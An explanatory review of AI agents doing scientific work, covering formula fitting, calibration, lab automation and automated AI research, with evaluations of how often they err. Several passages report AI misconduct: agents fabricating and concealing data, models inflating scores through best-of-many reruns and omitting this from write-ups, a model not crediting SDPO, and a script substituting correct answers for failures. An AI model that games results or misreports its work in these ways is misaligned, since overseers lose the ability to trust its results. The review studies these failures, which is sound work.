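In *From Data to Theory*, Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026) built an agent that recalls a formula from memory, turns it into code, fits it to data and judges the fit. They ran it on GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. Both models handled two textbook laws about metals correctly. They had more trouble with Kuhn's equation, which gives the energy needed to excite an electron in a chain-like molecule:

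ΔE = h²(N + 1)/(8mL²) + V₀(1 − 1/N).

N is the number of electrons shared along the chain, L is the chain's length, h is Planck's constant and m is the electron's mass. V₀, the energy for an infinitely long chain, is the only fitted parameter. The data covered spiral molecules with 6 to 16 benzene rings.

| Formula | Source | Fitted V₀ (electronvolts) | R² | Typical error (electronvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
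| h²N/(8mL²) + V₀ | GPT-4's memory | 1.600 | 0.976 | 0.030 |
| h²(N + 1)/(8mL²) + V₀ | GPT-5's memory | 1.581 | 0.971 | 0.033 |
| Complete equation | GPT-5, from a paper | 1.619 | 0.977 | 0.030 |

Neither model reproduced the whole equation. GPT-4's version has two mistakes, but it fits almost exactly as well as the correct equation and gives a V₀ close to the expected 1.6. It passed every numerical check available to the agent.

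This happens because V₀ can make up for the missing factor. N, the number of shared electrons, is four per ring plus two, so it ranges from 26 to 66 across the molecules. Leaving out (1 − 1/N) makes the prediction too high by V₀/N, which is about 0.06 electronvolts for the shortest molecule and 0.02 for the longest. The average is 0.038, and the fit lowers V₀ by that amount, from 1.619 to 1.581. The omission then changes each prediction by at most 0.024 electronvolts, less than the typical error of the correct equation.

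This calculation also suggests that the paper misreports one of GPT-4's fits. When GPT-4 took the equation from the literature, it produced the same incomplete formula that GPT-5 had given from memory, so the same data must give the same fit. Alfred and Sundararaghavan instead list the V₀ and R² of GPT-4's earlier formula.

Holding back some of the molecules as test data would not have helped much, because the complete equation and GPT-5's remembered version nearly agree over the whole fitted range. The test molecules would have to come from outside that range. For a molecule with two rings, the formulas differ by about 0.12 electronvolts, four times the typical error, which would expose the mistake if Kuhn's equation holds for such short molecules. Alfred and Sundararaghavan suggest testing predictions outside the fitted range but did not try it.

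### An error message taken for an answer

When the agents had to find Kuhn's equation in a paper, GPT-5's first tool extracted only one character from the PDF. GPT-5 recognized the failure, switched to the web version and found the complete equation. GPT-4, which gave an incomplete formula, treated an error message as valid output and carried on. Many agents leave results unused in their reasoning traces, but GPT-4's error is more serious because it built on a result that didn't exist. The paper reporting the test does not print GPT-4's trace, so the incomplete formula could have come from its memory.

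A simple rule in the scaffold could stop the run when a retrieved document is almost empty. Alfred and Sundararaghavan propose checking retrieved text for expected terms, but have not tested this.

Tools can also return incomplete data without an error message. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, found 91 silent failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for scientific agents. Missing data and inconsistent searching or ranking were the most common. Fifty-two of the failures arose in the interfaces of the services that the tools call and 25 in the code that connects those services to the agent, so a better language model would not repair them.

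Agents also need to be allowed to report failure. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) cites an experiment in which seven models received tasks with too little data and were forbidden to report failure. They made up data in 57.1% of runs and concealed this in 20.6%. When they could report failure, concealment fell to 3.2%, but they still made up data in 55.6% of runs.

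### Checks that need only a few lines of arithmetic

Alfred and Sundararaghavan also asked for a version of Kuhn's equation for stretched molecules, for which no accepted formula exists. The agents gave different answers from run to run. One of GPT-5's formulas has two errors that anyone can find by putting in a few numbers. It squares the strain, so stretching a molecule by 10% makes it only 1% longer. The energy should peak when the molecule is stretched by 25%, but the formula's main strain term peaks at 12.5% and is back to zero at 25%.

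*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a project in which a researcher used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate graphene growing on copper from methane gas. The researcher had no experience with such simulations. The project had six stages, and each had to pass a numerical test before the next could begin.

In one test, with the chemical reaction switched off, methane's share of the gas must stay the same throughout the tube because nothing consumes it. Both assistants had first chosen an equation that ignores changes in the gas's density, although the density falls about fourfold as the gas heats up. Their simulations showed methane disappearing in a pattern that looked like real graphene growth. With the right equation and no reaction, the difference in methane's share between inlet and outlet fell below 0.01%.

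GPT set the gas speed at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The mistake survived 13 further prompts because the test at that stage examined the shape of the flow, which looked right at either speed. Dividing the volume of gas per second by the tube's cross-sectional area would have immediately given the correct speed.

In the most worrying case, Claude Opus 4.6's model covered 98.5% of the copper in half a second, about 200 times too fast, even though the mass balance was nearly perfect. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it in three successive answers with plausible physical arguments. A manual check of the equations found several errors, including an inverted formula for the gas density. Asking an agent whether its result makes sense is therefore a poor substitute for a calculation.

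Chiang and He tested their checks in only one project, without a comparison group, so we don't know how many errors such checks usually miss. Human review may still be necessary. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a case in which a simulation of tritium trapped in a material lacked an entire physical term. Automated checks alone did not reveal the omission, which people found through critical review and extensive testing.

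### A second model as a check

Park and colleagues tested whether other language models can review an agent's work. In one task, an agent running GPT-5-mini often left out an option needed to calculate heat flow correctly. Reviewers running GPT-5 compared its script with the manual and sent it back, which raised the share of correct scripts from 72% to 95%.

They then ran their full system 30 times on a calculation of how fast lithium moves through a liquid. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had harmless ones and four had silent ones. A single GPT-5 agent with the same instructions and tools had 12 silent errors and one obvious one. Four silent errors in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 31%, and that range applies only to this task.

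*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* reports a larger count for newer models on finite-element code. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could run and test their programs before submitting them, but 249 of the 926 submitted programs (27%) were wrong. In 70% of the wrong cases, the agent had relied on checks of general properties, such as symmetry, that an incorrect program can also have. In 28.5%, the test contained the same mistake as the program. For instance, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected answers.

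A separate tester can avoid this if it works out the expected answers independently. The study paired GPT-6 Astra as programmer with Claude Fable 5.1 as tester. Fable could run the program but not read its source code, and only Fable could approve it. The pair's estimated chance of being correct on three attempts in a row was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote the program alone.

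But Astra and Fable had to write those solo programs in one attempt, without running them, so some of the improvement may come from running and revising the code rather than from having a second model. Six of the pair's 85 approved programs were still wrong.

### Records and reruns

In *R-LAM* (Sureshkumar, 2026), the language model proposes each action in a fixed format. A separate program checks the action, carries it out and logs the inputs, outputs, software environment and any failure. If an agent continued after an error, as GPT-4 did, the log would show where.

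Sureshkumar tested R-LAM on small artificial workflows and on a five-step task that trained a simple classifier on breast cancer data. R-LAM logged all five steps, while an agent without it logged none, and both reached the same accuracy. This shows that the record-keeping works on a small scale, but not that R-LAM makes results more correct.

R-LAM can also replay a run by reusing the stored outputs. Nothing is recalculated, so the replay would reproduce GPT-4's wrong formula and its excellent R² every time. Rerunning the calculations is a stronger test, and using a different program or method is stronger still because it is less likely to repeat the same mistake.

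Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose two untested remedies. They want the record to include the plan, the tool calls, the data and model versions, and any human approvals. They also propose a reproducibility benchmark within the first year of their roadmap.

They distinguish verification, checking whether a workflow was built and carried out correctly, from validation, checking whether its result matches reality. For decisions with serious consequences, they recommend independent measurements that the agent does not control. Their cautionary example is an automated laboratory that reported dozens of new materials. Later analysis found that many were versions of known compounds, that the automated reading of the X-ray data fell short of expert standards, and that one compound had been in the training data. The robots had not malfunctioned, so a perfect log of their movements would not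 have exposed these errors.

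## Agents on real instruments and in open-ended research

Nearly all the agents described so far worked with simulators or tables of existing measurements, so they could repeat a trial whenever the budget allowed, and a bad choice damaged nothing. On a real instrument, a single trial can take hours, and a wrong command can break equipment or interrupt other people's work. Measurements also contain noise, and averaging n readings reduces the random error only by a factor of √n.

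Drift, a slow change in the instrument or its surroundings, can be worse than noise because averaging does not remove it. Suppose the room with the coffee cup warms from 20 to 22 °C overnight. After 10 minutes the coffee is at 51.1 °C instead of 50 °C. An agent that still assumes a 20 °C room will calculate a cooling rate of 0.081 per minute instead of 0.085, and averaging a hundred readings from that day would not correct the error. In a search that lasts several days, a setting may score best only because the agent tried it on a day when conditions raised the score.

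There is also no hidden answer to check against, and an agent's judgment of its own work can only partly substitute for one. Nägele and Marquardt asked SciExplorer, running on GPT-5 Pro, which of its attempts at each simulated mechanical system was best. It reliably picked a correct attempt if there was one, but when all of them were wrong, it often failed to pick the one closest to the truth.

### An experiment at a particle accelerator

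*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that carried out an experiment on the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, a machine in which electrons circulating in a ring produce X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. Any interruption to the beam stops dozens of experiments for at least half an hour, and sometimes for several hours.

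The experiment concerned insertion devices, arrays of magnets with an adjustable gap through which the beam passes. A user asked the agent, in ordinary language, to find the range of each device's gap over the past three days. The agent then had to move each gap from its maximum to its minimum and back, sampling 30 points. At each point it had to wait five seconds and measure the beam's height five times. The user wanted to know whether the height depends on the direction the gap is moving, an effect called hysteresis.

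The control system has more than 230,000 channels, so finding the right ones is a large part of the work. The agent searched a list of about 10,000 important channels, retrieved the old gap values, wrote and ran the scan, and plotted the results. It had to produce a complete plan before calling any tool, and an operator had to approve every command that changed the machine.

The plots showed no significant hysteresis, as the physicists expected. Hellert and colleagues report that preparation took a few minutes instead of the several hours they estimate an expert would need, which they describe as a speedup of two orders of magnitude. The scan itself takes about an hour either way, so if writing the script by hand would have taken four hours, the whole job fell from five hours to a little over one.

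This is one demonstration, and an expected null result is weak evidence that the agent measured the right thing, because a script that read the wrong channel could also have produced a plot without hysteresis. The user had fixed the scan in advance, so the agent automated a planned experiment and never used one measurement to choose the next setting, as it would in a closed loop. The demonstration also doesn't test a particular language model, since the system can use one on a local server or commercial ones such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

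### Calibrating a quantum processor

An agent calibrating a quantum processor has more decisions to make. For each qubit, the processor's basic unit, it has to find the frequency at which the qubit can be read out, then the frequency that excites it, and then the right pulse strength. Each measurement depends on earlier ones. *Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, June 2026) reported that an agent had done this for 108 of the 112 qubits on a superconducting processor in 4.7 hours, without human help. The agent ran in Claude Code on a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, further trained on records of earlier calibrations.

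The experts' help came before the agent moved to the large processor. They first supervised every step on a one-qubit device, and the model summarized the successful sessions as reusable procedures. The agent then worked by itself on a 16-qubit device, calling an expert whenever it met an unfamiliar error, and each solution was added to the procedures.

The procedures let the agent save a parameter only if the fitted curve explains more than 90% of the variation in the data, with at least ten points per oscillation and a strong enough signal. Separate control software determines which qubits the agent can safely measure at the same time. Xu and colleagues state that the thresholds for saving a parameter keep its error below 5%, citing the Cramér–Rao bound. But that bound gives the smallest error an unbiased estimate can achieve, so it cannot guarantee that errors stay below 5%.

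One check addresses a problem from the calibration tests, that the wrong signal can still give a good fit. A qubit can absorb one microwave photon or, at a different frequency, two, and both processes produce clean oscillations. In theory, doubling the drive strength doubles the speed of a one-photon oscillation but quadruples that of a two-photon one. The agent therefore checks that doubling the drive strength roughly doubles the oscillation speed. If it doesn't, the agent goes back to look for the right frequency.

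An expert calibrated the same processor by hand. In the table, the relaxation time is how long a qubit keeps its energy, and the dephasing time is how long it keeps the phase of its quantum state; longer is better for both.

| | Expert | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits with a valid relaxation time | 112 | 108 |
| Median relaxation time (microseconds) | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| Qubits with a valid dephasing time | 110 | 102 |
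| Median dephasing time (microseconds) | 14.4 | 7.9 |

The agent was four to five times faster than the expert, but it only got close to each qubit's "sweet spot", where magnetic noise disturbs the qubit least. The expert tuned each qubit to that point. Xu and colleagues give this difference as the reason that the qubits tuned by the agent had a 45% shorter dephasing time. The agent may have saved some time by skipping the fine-tuning needed to reach the sweet spot.

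If a run on the large processor revealed a problem, the procedures were repaired on the smaller device and tried again, until a run passed without human intervention. Because the process stopped at the first such run, that run also doesn't show how often the procedures succeed without human help.

It is also unclear how much the language model added. Once experts have written the decision rules and thresholds, an ordinary program could follow many of them, and comparing the agent with such a program would be more informative than comparing it with a person working by hand. Xu and colleagues tried another language model, Kimi K2.6, which made 69 tool calls without reliably carrying out the requested measurement. But Kimi K2.6 had neither the extra training nor the same scaffold, so the test does not show which of the two mattered.

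### Nights at a robotic laboratory

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a closed loop on physical samples at the A-Lab in Berkeley. Robots mix powders, bake them and examine the products with X-rays through the night. A custom agent interprets the results and proposes the next round, while people refine the machines and set the research direction.

The work stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. If the robots cannot restart it, a graduate student gets an email and a Slack alert, and can log in remotely, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Ordinary equipment can also be an obstacle. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

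According to Sisson, the A-Lab runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The number of alerts per hundred samples would better measure its autonomy, and the number of results that survive an independent check would better measure its science. The A-Lab is evidently the automated laboratory that Ferreira da Silva and colleagues give as a cautionary example. Its 2023 paper in *Nature* was corrected after outside researchers questioned its claims.

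### Inventing a training method

At the accelerator and on the quantum processor, people chose the question and the method before the agent started. In open-ended research, the agent also has to decide what is worth trying. Machine learning is a convenient field for testing this because the agent can run all the experiments on a computer.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Each was given a strong existing method for improving a language model after its main training and had to invent a better one. The test compared their results with SDPO, a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent's score was its gain over the existing method as a share of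 SDPO's gain.

Sol first appeared to reach 35%, but its method made training much slower. At similar training times, and counting only the changes the task allowed, it reached 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their scores by rerunning nearly identical training and keeping the best result. Random variation between runs then raises the score even if the method is no better, as it does when picking the best-scoring of many designs. Both models acknowledged this in their transcripts, where Fable 5 gave the purpose of its extra runs as "to fish for better checkpoints". Sol did not report its extra runs in its write-up, and Fable 5 referred to them only briefly.

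Newer models did better, but their task was easier because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention SDPO in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Even models that had memorized the paper or were given its text did not match the original result, so they had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

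A published method is a hard standard to meet, since researchers rarely publish the many ideas that fail. A human team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have come up with nothing, and Owen and Bye do not compare the agents with one. Fable 5's score may understate what such a model can do, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026).

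### Papers graded by people who know the answer

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on research that has no single score to improve. They gave it the main questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked researchers who had written the papers to review what it wrote. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that the data reaching a model no longer resemble the data it was built for.

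The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. For each paper, it had $3,000 of model use, additional GPU time, access to the open web and five days, which the researchers extended to six. They also stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold and to ask for a more readable draft.

The agent did all the engineering by itself, including repairing faulty GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called a "huge leap".

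The agent's first ideas were reasonable, and both reviewers said the ideas resembled their own early approaches, but it abandoned them too quickly. On the personas question, it planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and never returned to them, though more than 100 hours remained. Both runs ended with over half of the model budget unspent.

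The agent also received good criticism from a second instance of the model, which reviewed each draft, never accepted one, and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of redesigning the experiments. This resembles the context-stickiness that Akke and colleagues found in laboratory searches, where agents kept their choices close to what was already in the prompt, though the two tasks are very different.

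Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex. Sol found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but used its whole budget in just over two days and again produced an underpowered negative result. It reported that result honestly, whereas the same model hid its reruns in Owen and Bye's test. One possible reason is that Owen and Bye gave it a number to raise, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper. A couple of runs can't establish this, but it would be worth testing because calibration and tuning agents always have a number to raise.

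The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They released the reviews and many of the records so others can check their interpretation. As in Owen and Bye's test, no human researcher worked under the same limits. The original authors had months, and many people would also write a weak paper in six days.

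### A community of 936 agents

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail in a particular way. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarizes a much larger study from November 2026, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. People supplied the topics, computers and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

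The agents were good at checking numbers. In their audits, they recalculated headline findings from the saved output and reproduced every claim they tested. Twenty of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected themselves before publishing, some more than once. The agents were much worse at interpreting results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed, the same mistake Opus 4.8 made in Kirgis and colleagues' test.

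Reviews were far more useful when the reviewer ran or read the code. Agents that saw only the text of a paper caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so the objection was almost no help in telling faulty drafts from corrected ones. When another agent turned 276 review comments into scripts and ran them on the original data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones overturned a paper's main conclusion. The reviewers were therefore only moderately good at judging which criticisms mattered.

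In one case, an agent acting as a journal editor read the code of three submissions and found that each had a serious mismatch between its code and its claims. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own study and withdrew it because benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

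The study also compares 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the agents' papers about two points higher out of ten for rigour and 0.4 points lower for novelty. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. These ratings are weak evidence because the Gemini models judged the papers from the text alone. The study tested 21 setups in which a language model did the same, and all of them failed a simple check that used papers with the words scrambled.

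The gap is larger within one research area, continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones). Of 125 agent studies, 20% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. But the human papers all came from major conferences, which favour novelty when selecting papers, so the gap between agents and typical researchers is probably smaller.

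### Success rates in daily use

The agents that people use every day work on less ambitious tasks. The most detailed figures on them come from OpenAI, which also makes the agents. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often coding agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

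| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. An agent that monitors a calibration for problems may therefore be much more dependable than one that writes the simulator, although OpenAI did not measure either.

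Whether a 46% success rate saves time depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, and the person has to do it from scratch whenever the agent fails. Delegating it saves 0.46 × 180, or about 83 minutes on average, minus the time spent checking. At a 25% success rate, the saving before checking is 45 minutes. A failure that the check misses could easily waste more time than that.

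OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the increase since March does not measure ability alone. The rate would rise without any better model if researchers learned which tasks agents do well, while the increase would understate the improvement if they gave agents more ambitious tasks. The company could separate these effects by having researchers list suitable tasks in advance, then assigning each task at random to a person, the March agent or the October agent. Reviewers could grade the work without knowing which of the three had done it.

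Epoch AI graded six newer models on tasks from its own work, against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met it. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, so a top benchmark score did not guarantee acceptable work.
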